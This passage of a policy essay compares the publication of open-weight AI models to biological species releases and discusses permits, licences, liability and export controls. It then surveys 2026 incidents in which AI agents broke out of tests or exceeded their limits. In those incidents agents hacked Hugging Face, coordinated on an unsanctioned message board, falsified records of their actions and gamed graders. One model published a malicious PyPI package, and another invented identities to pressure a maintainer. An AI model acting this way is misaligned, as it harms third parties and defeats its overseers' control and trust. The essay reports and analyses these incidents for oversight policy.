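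That reassurance is temporary. Kimi K3 finished the 32-step attack in only one of ten attempts, so open models were still unreliable at long tasks in July. But if they stay four to seven months behind closed models, they will soon be able to do what closed models can do now, and providers will then achieve less by cutting off an agent.

Forgetting an agent counts as escape, through abandonment. The post also says that the person behind Automaton wants to create self-replicating agents and let them loose, which would be a release in the full biological sense. Vitalik Buterin, a prominent figure in cryptocurrency, tried and failed to explain why this was a bad idea.

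### Is publication itself the release?

Publishing a model's weights can be called a release because the developer can foresee that some users will abandon running agents. If one downloader in 100,000 does so, a model with a million downloads will leave about ten abandoned agents. The developer can expect this without knowing which users will be careless. Publication is also the last point at which a single decision can prevent all ten.

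Developers who want the weights to be public generally still expect somebody to manage the agents, and most users probably do manage them. Classifying the publication of weights as a release of agents would ignore the people who build, start and neglect those agents. It would also put Automaton in the same category as a company whose customer forgot to turn an agent off.

Publishing model weights is more like selling pets than freeing deer. A dealer who sells thousands of turtles knows that some buyers will release theirs into ponds, but biologists still record those turtles as escapes from their owners. A developer who publishes weights likewise supplies models that others may let loose. This classification does not excuse the supplier, and rules on publication could still be justified because later controls have to reach each holder of a copy separately.

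A developer can fairly argue that its own model adds little if an equally capable one is already openly available, but this argument doesn't apply to the most capable open model so far.

### The benefits of open weights

Users value the same features that make publication risky. AISI notes that organisations can run an open model privately, adapt it to their own work and rely on it because no supplier can change or withdraw it. The US government's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had already shown that users can lose access to a model. Outside researchers can also do safety research that requires the weights, including some of AISI's own work.

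In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. According to CBS News, they argued that openness increases transparency, helps people find and fix vulnerabilities, and gives defenders tools comparable to the attackers'. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder. Both sides have money at stake, since NVIDIA sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

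The best evidence for the defensive benefit is Hugging Face's investigation of its own breach. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company analysed the intrusion largely with AI. Commercial models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of this work because their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. The staff used the open model GLM-5.2 instead. According to SC Media, AI agents helped them analyse more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. Running the model in-house also kept stolen credentials and attack data from leaving the company, and Hugging Face advised other defenders to have such a model ready before they need it.

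Anthropic could meet part of this need by giving verified defenders a version with fewer restrictions, although they would still have to send their data outside their organization. The investigation also succeeded with a model that was months behind the best closed models. This supports keeping capable open models available, but it is a weaker argument for publishing each stronger model as soon as it exists.

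Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of the AI risk management organisation SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. An Epoch AI result published in October supports Papadatos on speed. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

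## Permits, licences and liability for release

Hulme and colleagues proposed in 2008 that nobody should release an alien species without a permit. An authority would grant one only after a risk assessment in which the applicant showed that the benefits exceed the costs. This burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because the organism is then not released.

A developer who publishes weights is like a seed supplier and does not itself release an agent, so the rule doesn't automatically apply. But publication is the last point at which one decision covers every copy, so it is the natural place to try the rule.

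### Testing an organism before release

Before practitioners of biological control release an imported insect or fungus to attack a pest, they need to know what else it will attack. For an insect that eats a weed, they list plants to test, starting with the weed's nearest relatives, then crops and more distant species. In a no-choice test, researchers shut the insect in with one plant from the list and see whether it feeds, lays eggs and raises young there. In a choice test, they offer it the weed as well. A hungry caged insect will often accept a plant it would ignore in a field, so no-choice tests show roughly the widest range of plants it can attack.

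Researchers tested a Japanese psyllid (a small sap-sucking insect) on about 90 kinds of plant before Britain licensed its release against Japanese knotweed in 2010. The first releases were at a few monitored sites, where the psyllid struggled to establish itself. Host-range tests are much better at predicting what an insect can eat than whether it will thrive.

An accurate test can also fail to prevent harm. In the late 1960s Canada and then the United States released a European weevil, *Rhinocyllus conicus*, to control musk thistle. Cage tests had shown that it could breed on thistles native to North America, but officials expected it to prefer musk thistle, and few people then valued the native ones. By the 1990s the ecologist Svata Louda and her colleagues were finding the weevil in native thistles, where it destroyed much of the seed.

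### A permit for an open-weight agentic model

No government runs such a scheme for AI models. A close translation of the biological one might look like this:

| | Biological control agent | Open-weight agentic model |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The body that wants to release it | The developer that first publishes the weights, or anyone who publishes a version with substantially greater abilities |
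| Worst-case test | The insect alone with a plant it should not eat | The model with its safeguards removed, connected to good agent software |
| Ordinary test | The insect with a choice of plants | The model as the developer intends to publish it |
| Point of comparison | The harm the weed already does, and other ways to control it | The most capable model already public |
| Decision | A plant health or environment authority | A public authority, with a testing institute to advise it |

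The worst-case test matters more for a model than for an insect because users routinely remove the refusals from open models, while nobody breeds a released insect to be more harmful. Evaluators would therefore remove the refusals first, by abliteration or further training, and then give the model tools, a budget and a sealed network. They would measure whether it can break into another machine, copy itself there, pay for computing power and keep running when someone tries to stop it. Running the same tests on the strongest model already public would show how much capability the new one adds.

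The evaluators will find it hard to decide how much further training to do, since a criminal group with more money could do more. The list of tests also has no natural order. A weevil that eats musk thistle is more likely to eat another thistle than an oak, but success at repairing software gives no such guide to what else a general-purpose model can do. Agent software will also keep improving after the permit is granted, so the same weights may be able to do more a year later.

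Weighing benefits against costs is harder still. If, as assumed earlier, a million downloads lead to ten abandoned agents, and eight of them would have existed anyway, built on an older model, then the application concerns only the other two. If each costs $50,000 to find and clean up, the added cost is $100,000, which the benefits of a useful model would easily exceed. But if one abandoned agent in a thousand does a billion dollars' worth of damage, the expected cost of the two is about $2 million, nearly all of it from the rare case. These figures are invented, and nobody has good ones for the rare case, so the decision would often depend on who bears the burden of proof.

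In the United States, the Constitution might put the burden of proof on the government. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should have First Amendment protections. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship procedure and required the censor to prove its case and get a prompt court ruling. If judges applied that standard to weights, the government would have to show that a model was too dangerous to publish, which is the reverse of what Hulme and colleagues proposed.

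### What staged release can do

A permit could require developers to release a model in stages, first to testers, then as a hosted service, then as weights for selected researchers, and finally as published weights. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, which it published in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. Each stage gives outsiders time to find problems and repair their own systems while the developer can still stop the release.

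Users of a hosted model cannot change its weights, so a hosted stage reveals little about what people will do once they can. Sharing weights with selected researchers risks a leak. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted the files publicly. This was an escape under the reordered key, since Meta had meant to keep the weights within a limited group.

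Once a model's weights are published, the authority has no later stage at which to stop the release. It can refuse a permit for the developer's next model and order platforms to take the file down, but neither measure removes copies that people have already downloaded. A weights file can reach every country on the day it is published, whereas the knotweed psyllid would have taken years to spread across one country and could have died out at its first few release sites.

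### Why a model licence is not a permit

The word "licence" has two meanings here. An export licence is a permit, which a government issues to allow an act that would otherwise be unlawful. A model licence comes from the developer and sets out what users may do with material the developer claims to own. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows any use provided the copyright notice stays attached. Other developers forbid certain uses, such as writing malware.

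To enforce such a ban, the developer has to learn of the breach, identify the person responsible and sue in a court with jurisdiction over them. It must also prove that it has rights to enforce. Copyright in weights is uncertain because no human wrote the numbers, and a contract binds only those who agreed to it, which may not include someone who got the file from a third party. People harmed by the agent generally cannot sue under the licence. Nothing in the file stops someone from ignoring the terms, and if an agent copies itself to a stranger's server, there is no licensee to sue.

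Model licences influence companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect, including those that host open models for others. But these companies are also among the most likely to supervise their agents. Some laws also encourage developers to drop licence restrictions. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* notes that licence terms partly determined whether open weights were exempt from a 2025 American export rule. In the European Union (EU), a developer that forbids commercial use loses the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models.

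### The law in December 2026

Neither the EU nor the United States requires a permit to publish weights.

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or closed. A Chinese developer that offers such a model in the EU has the same duties.

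That is the existing law closest to the permit in the table, but the developer does the assessment itself and doesn't have to wait for approval. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this would achieve little once the weights are published. The rules also don't cover most people who modify a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who changes a model generally becomes responsible as its new provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

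American states rely mainly on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its definition of deployment includes giving others a model to modify or copy. The largest developers must publish a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risks, including a model evading the control of its developer or user. Each breach can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, but developers that make the required disclosures do not need permission to release a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar.

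The federal government examines some models before release. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 led to a testing framework, which officials showed to AI companies on 4 August but have not published. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber skills, and companies submit them voluntarily. American open-weight models are excluded, though they might come under review later if their abilities increase sharply. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the framework a de facto licensing system.

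Excluding open models is backwards if the aim is to prevent uncontrolled agents, because a developer can withdraw a closed model after a mistake but not an open one. The exclusion makes more sense if the aim is to examine the models with the strongest cyber skills, since open models trail closed ones by some months.

### Export controls

Export controls have followed a similar pattern. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights, as Mondaq describes. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best published one. Tech Policy Press attributes the exemption for open models to the fact that weights cannot be contained once published. That is a good reason not to control copies of published weights, but it has little bearing on whether to allow publication in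 the first place. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that the exemption left most open-source development outside controls meant to slow China's progress.

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was also an export control. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, could have either model (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone worldwide (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The department ended the directive on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*).

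To comply with such an order, the developer of an open-weight model would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy. Just Security points out that these checks would destroy what makes a model open and do little about domestic misuse.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A November 2026 rule focuses on computing power. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, remote access to more than a set amount of computing (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). The requirement also covers remote access used to train or supply models for such companies (Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026)). The same rule rescinded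 the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department had already said it would not enforce. The new rule may reduce the number of powerful models that Chinese companies can train, but it does not stop them from publishing the models they do train.

### The dispute over open weights

The July industry letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), accepts that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but it opposes any prohibition. It argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that having only a few of them creates single points of failure. The letter had more than 230 signatories when Lawfare described it. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

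Anthropic doesn't want a ban either. Dario Amodei wrote in its statement that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He added that banning American businesses from using Chinese ones would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, could be exempt.

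Of these positions, mandatory testing comes closest to the rule that Hulme and colleagues proposed. The signatories of the industry letter prefer "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". That is reasonable for most products, because a regulator can act on the first injuries and a manufacturer can recall the rest of the stock. But once a model's weights have been published, no later decision can cover every copy, so demonstrated harm comes too late. Officials who must approve a model before anyone has used it, however, will see its possible harms more clearly than its benefits, and nobody can point to the discoveries that a refusal prevented.

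Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but thinks that restrictions may favour large firms, and that sophisticated actors would obtain advanced capabilities anyway. The cost of a permit does weigh more heavily on small developers. Requiring permits only above a capability threshold would exempt most of them, as long as officials did not gradually lower the threshold.

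Most of the American politicians who want a ban are concerned with Chinese models rather than open weights in general. After a seven-month investigation, two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives urged a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure (Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*). They worry about espionage, dependence on Beijing and the copying of American models. The administration has considered stronger measures, including sanctions and a plan to put Chinese labs on a trade blacklist (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026). By November officials had imposed no restrictions on the Chinese companies and were discussing whether to make American firms disclose their use of Chinese models (Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs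 forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*).

A ban on use differs from a release permit. It could protect a government office from a flawed model, but the weights would remain available to anyone who ignored the ban. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some future models might pose such extreme risks that developers should not publish their weights, at least at first. That conclusion applies to particular models and is compatible with a permit system.

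### Liability when a stranger has changed the model

Where no permit is needed, the prospect of paying for damage might still make developers careful. Hulme and colleagues took three conditions for liability to work from the EU's Environmental Liability Directive: an identifiable polluter, quantifiable damage, and a causal link between the two.

Suppose a company publishes a coding model. A stranger removes its refusals and posts the result under a false name. Someone else builds an agent on that version, then loses interest and leaves it running. The agent copies itself to a dental clinic's server and corrupts the patient records.

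| Party | Identifiable? | Causal link to the damage |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes | Weak, because two other people acted in between |
| The stranger who removed the refusals | Perhaps, if the platform kept records | Moderate, if the refusals would have prevented the damage |
| The person who left the agent running | Often not | Strong |

The party who is easiest to find has the weakest link to the damage. If the weights are on the clinic's server, investigators can compare them with published models, since light modification barely changes most of them. The comparison identifies the parent model but not the people who modified or ran it. If the agent relied on a model hosted elsewhere, the clinic's server will hold no weights, but the model's host may have a customer's payment details.

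Damage from an uncontrolled AI agent is easier to quantify than damage from an invasive species. A clinic whose systems were disrupted has repair invoices and a record of cancelled appointments, whereas there is no invoice for the seeds a native thistle loses to an introduced insect. Liability is harder to enforce when an agent takes a little computing power from each of 50,000 machines, because the total loss may be large but few owners would find it worth suing for their share.

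A claim against the developer would usually fail on causation. A court would ask whether the damage would have happened if the developer had not published the model, and the developer could answer that the stranger would have used another open model. The developer could also argue that the stranger's deliberate act broke the chain of causation. This second defence is weakened by how common it is to remove refusals, which the developer could hardly call unforeseeable. However, the developer might have foreseen that someone would remove the model's refusals without foreseeing that an agent would get into a clinic's records.

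A permit that required testing the model without its safeguards would help settle who is liable. If the tests showed that the model could copy itself to other machines, the developer knew of the danger when it released the model. If they showed no such ability and a third party's later training added it, responsibility shifts to the third party. The test report would therefore be useful evidence in court even if the permitting authority had approved the release.

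The Environmental Liability Directive states that liability does not suit widespread, diffuse pollution whose effects nobody can trace to particular acts. Other arrangements can compensate victims in such cases. After a large tanker spill, for example, an international fund financed by oil importers covers damage beyond what the shipowner must pay. Developers of capable open models could finance a similar fund, and a victim would then need to prove only that an uncontrolled agent had caused the loss. If every developer paid the same amount, however, the fund would give none of them a reason to be more careful, so each developer's contribution would have to vary with its models' test results.

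### Open-source software under the new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Unlike the 1985 directive it replaces, it expressly covers software and AI systems. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so models released earlier, such as Kimi K3, remain under the old rules.

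The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who publishes a model for free is exempt. If a company later builds that model into a product it sells, the company, not the hobbyist, is liable for the defects. It is less clear whether the directive covers an AI company that gives weights away to attract customers to its paid service. The directive treats software as commercial if users provide money or, in most cases, personal data in exchange, and someone who downloads weights may provide neither. Courts will also have to decide whether a weights file counts as software, because the directive does not cover mere information.

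Suppose a court finds the developer's activity in the clinic's case commercial. The clinic still cannot claim, because only natural persons can, and the directive does not cover the loss of data used for professional purposes. A patient who received the wrong drug because of a corrupted record could claim. The stranger's involvement would not by itself reduce the developer's liability, because the directive does not allow a reduction on that ground when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The developer could reply that the model had no defect until the stranger changed it. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively hard to prove, the court can presume either one once the patient shows that it is likely.

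The gap is large for uncontrolled agents because most of the victims so far have been companies and public bodies, which must rely on national negligence rules. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier where AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Releases abroad

An obvious objection to national permits is that developers in other countries will keep publishing models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, according to Lawfare. An American permit for American developers would not have covered that model or other Chinese models. By mid-2026 Chinese models accounted for about 61 per cent of the text processed through OpenRouter, a large service that passes requests on to many models. Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis of about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face (National Law Review's *Choosing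 Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*).

Organisms released in one country can also spread to others that never assessed the risk. The cactus moth, which had cleared vast areas of prickly pear in Australia, was released on the Caribbean island of Nevis in 1957 for the same purpose. In 1989 it was found in Florida, where it attacked native cacti that nobody wanted to control. It is uncertain how the moth got there, but no American authority had weighed the risk to those cacti before the release on Nevis. Countries still require permits for their own releases, partly because the sea delays most arrivals and inspectors can intercept some of them. People can download a file from a foreign website without that delay.

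A government can apply the duty to any developer that offers a model in its market, wherever the developer is based, as the EU does. It can also forbid hosting companies on its territory to offer models that have not passed its tests. Such a ban would not cover people who run the weights privately, including those most likely to misuse them. Amodei proposes limiting access to chips so that developers beyond the reach of American law have less to publish. He also accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree to some of it because biological weapons made with AI would threaten China too.

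Beijing may also restrict releases for its own reasons. In October 2026 it proposed new export controls that could cover AI models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, takes the proposal as a sign that Beijing can cut off the supply of models, but not that it is doing so now. A government that controls exports for strategic advantage might still approve a model that is dangerous mainly to other countries.

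Regulators can partly answer the objection by comparing each application with the best model already public. A domestic model that only matches a public foreign one should get a permit easily. Refusing a permit to a model ahead of all the others would make a difference only until another developer caught up.

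## Escapes from tests and deployments

In the best-known incidents of 2026, agents reached other people's computers while companies were still testing or training the models. The models were closed, so requiring a permit to publish weights would not have prevented this. News reports called most of these incidents escapes, but whether a case is an escape in the biologists' sense depends on what was supposed to contain the agent and what failed.

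### Agents that crossed a boundary

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents worked in isolated environments without open internet access, and OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model, trained for persistence and teamwork, that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

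OpenAI's technical report traces the problem to May, when agents in training runs could not get files they needed and began leaving notes for one another on an internal server. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed part of this activity. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server to pass messages, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The server failed under the agents' activity on 4 July. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

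Agents reached the internet again the next day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two employees of that testing organisation and one from Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

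Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to a computing cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's private network and its internal messaging system. They went from a single process to several clusters in less than 13 hours. During the intrusion, they used a stranger's account at a storage service and a customer's rented environment at the cloud company Modal.

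Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit was not exploitable. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could pass without solving the task, whereas early press accounts said they were looking for the test's answers. METR's evidence is limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and let OpenAI redact non-public information.

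Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days later without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a day after agents attacking its research systems set off an alert. The agents had gained administrator control of a cloud cluster there, and staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with the family of models behind the agents, but it later found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July.

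### Tests connected to the internet by mistake

Irregular is an Israeli security company that tests models for AI developers. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google as companies that disclosed hacking incidents from tests that Irregular oversaw. The test environments should have been cut off from the internet, but someone had set them up incorrectly.

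The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which one of its models had broken into a real organisation's systems. In each run the model had to find a hidden piece of information by attacking a fictional company, and was told it had no internet access.

In four of the six runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real, but did not stop. In another run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

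In the most unusual incident, Mythos 5 found fictional setup instructions that told employees to install a software package that did not exist, so it created a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner. The hidden code sent credentials from the scanner to Mythos 5, which used them to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

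OpenAI's case closely resembled the four Opus runs. OpenAI (2026) describes a model that, during outside testing, attacked a real website because the site's address matched the name of a fictional target. The model also found and used credentials to operate the site.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test by the cybersecurity firm Irregular. It guessed a password at one company and found login details for the others in public online records. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's view that it did not need to announce the incident because Gemini stopped itself each time and the safety checks had worked. Gemini had already entered the companies' systems by the time it stopped. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* adds that one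 of these companies, too, shared its name with the fictional target. Meta has published less detail.

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, and said that the models had not subverted any safeguards. He called the repair very straightforward, but finding the fault took much longer. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, and it began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to look. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

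### Tests with deliberate internet access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a simulated network attack with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

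Most of the actions came from one Mythos 5 agent that tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer for approval. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

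AISI had made the task harder than it intended. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could only succeed by going beyond the task's limits. But agents also went beyond those limits in runs where they had everything they needed. The instructions listed the networks agents were allowed to attack and some systems they were not, but didn't specify how they could use the internet.

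The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on the morning of the 28th. Staff ended every run within an hour. AISI stresses that no agent escaped its test environment or tried to.

### Incidents disclosed from September to November

In September, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing routine data collection had used hacking techniques on websites that did not provide what they needed, including American and Australian government sites. Other agents had sent training and test data to outside services, and 53 of the cases involved images people had uploaded. Anthropic reported a fourth hacking incident the same month.

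AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a second-hand Russian account of a BleepingComputer report, describes an experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs. Its agents had to obtain official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, under repeated instructions never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 of them began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the relevant benchmark. In one three-hour period, Epoch AI recorded 36,411 requests to a test address it had set up and more than 200 attempts to read its evaluation logs. Some agents pretended to be staff. The researchers then moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, but some agents recognised the substitution and got back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

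On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, and Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI was uncertain of the cause. Later that month, Anthropic published escape rates from a honeypot study, in which researchers set out bait to see how an agent responds. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) classes this as a controlled study rather than an incident.

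Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests and training, and AISI found no clear sign of similar activity elsewhere. This may partly be because developers keep detailed transcripts of tests and reviewed them closely after July. The safeguards on commercial models would also have blocked some of the behaviour, but Transformer points out that some customers, and the developers' own employees, can use models without those safeguards. In ordinary deployments, the most likely route may still be the forgotten personal agent, which needs no unusual abilities.

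### Was any case a full escape?

No known incident was a full escape, in which an agent runs where its developer cannot shut it down.

| Case | Was there confinement? | Who opened it? | Did the weights leave? | Could the operator stop the agent? | How long until detection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes | The agents | No report of it | Yes | 11 days from the July internet access to the decisive alert |
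| Anthropic's models at Irregular | Intended, but the set-up was faulty | People, by mistake | No | Yes | Up to about three months |
| Google's model at Irregular | Intended, but the set-up was faulty | People, by mistake | No report of it | Yes; Google says it stopped itself | Irregular told the developers about two months later |
| OpenAI's and Meta's models at Irregular | Intended, but the set-up was faulty | People, by mistake | No report of it | Yes | Unknown; Irregular told the developers in late July |
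| AISI's runs | Only from AISI's other systems | AISI, on purpose | No report of it | Yes, within an hour | Up to three days |
| OpenAI's agents on government sites | Disputed | Unclear | No report of it | No sign that it could not | Apparently weeks or months |
| Trajectory Labs | None at first, then a local copy of the site | The researchers, then the agents | No report of it | No sign that it could not | Unknown |
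| OpenAI's email scripts | The agent did not leave | Nobody | No report of it | Yes | Unknown; disclosed within weeks |

Agents wrote programs that ran on other people's computers. At Hugging Face, a small script checked for new commands every five seconds and sent back the results. Mythos 5's package ran on 15 systems. In both cases, the model stayed where its operators had started it, and the program only carried out instructions or sent back data. If OpenAI had ended its test runs on 12 July, the Hugging Face script could have kept checking for commands, but no agent would have been running to send them.

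Shutting down an agent does not remove what it has left behind, and later agents can use it. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found keys and code from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access.

The operators could stop the agents in the well-documented cases, though on 27 June OpenAI's staff looked at a misbehaving run and let it continue. The version of the research model that turned up in late July shows that a developer may not know everything it has running. None of these cases tested whether an agent could keep itself running on outside computers.

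### Stolen weights

An outsider or an employee who wants to use a model can steal its weights, even though the developer meant to keep it confined. The theft requires no action by the model, so even a model that never misbehaves in a test can escape this way.

Theft would remove the developer's control in one step, which no agent is known to have done. But a criminal group that runs a stolen model on its own machines can still turn it off, much as a gang that steals mink for breeding keeps them captive. The group loses control too if it abandons a running agent or posts the weights online.

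The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA shows how quickly model weights can get out. The nearest case in 2026 involved unauthorized access, with no reported theft of weights. In April, members of a private online forum gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model through a system reserved for outside contractors. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* notes that Anthropic had limited the model to 40 large technology companies because hackers might find it useful. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, dates the breach to within days of that release. The forum members had reached the model without removing it from Anthropic's control, so Anthropic could still lock them out.

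A thief could also stay hidden for longer than the agents of 2026 did, because those agents caused outages, odd network traffic and alerts on their operators' own systems. Once a thief runs copied weights elsewhere, the developer has nothing to monitor. After the July attack, OpenAI moved the weights of the research models involved into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations.

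### The dispute over "rogue"

Writing about the September disclosures, Higgins (2026) argues in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* that calling agents "rogue" lets companies avoid responsibility. The word implies that an agent independently decided to do something prohibited, he says, whereas OpenAI could have told its agents not to hack and apparently had not. His evidence is mostly indirect and includes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned a review of the agents' internet access but not any restrictions.

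OpenAI had restricted the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack with network controls. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. At least one agent declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Others researched ways to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined.

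Transformer replies more generally that in every case the models did things that neither their developers nor their operators wanted. AISI's agents had been through their developers' safety training, and Anthropic's guidelines for Claude say it should almost never lie. Nobody had told the agent to invent false identities, and it continued after recognising that it was using the real GitHub, which hosts the software project. OpenAI called the July agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

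The companies are still responsible, just as a fur farmer is responsible when a mink chews through the wire the farmer chose. OpenAI trained a model for persistence, gave it some impossible tasks and let a run continue after an alert. Higgins is therefore right about responsibility, although he understates how far the agents' actions departed from their instructions.

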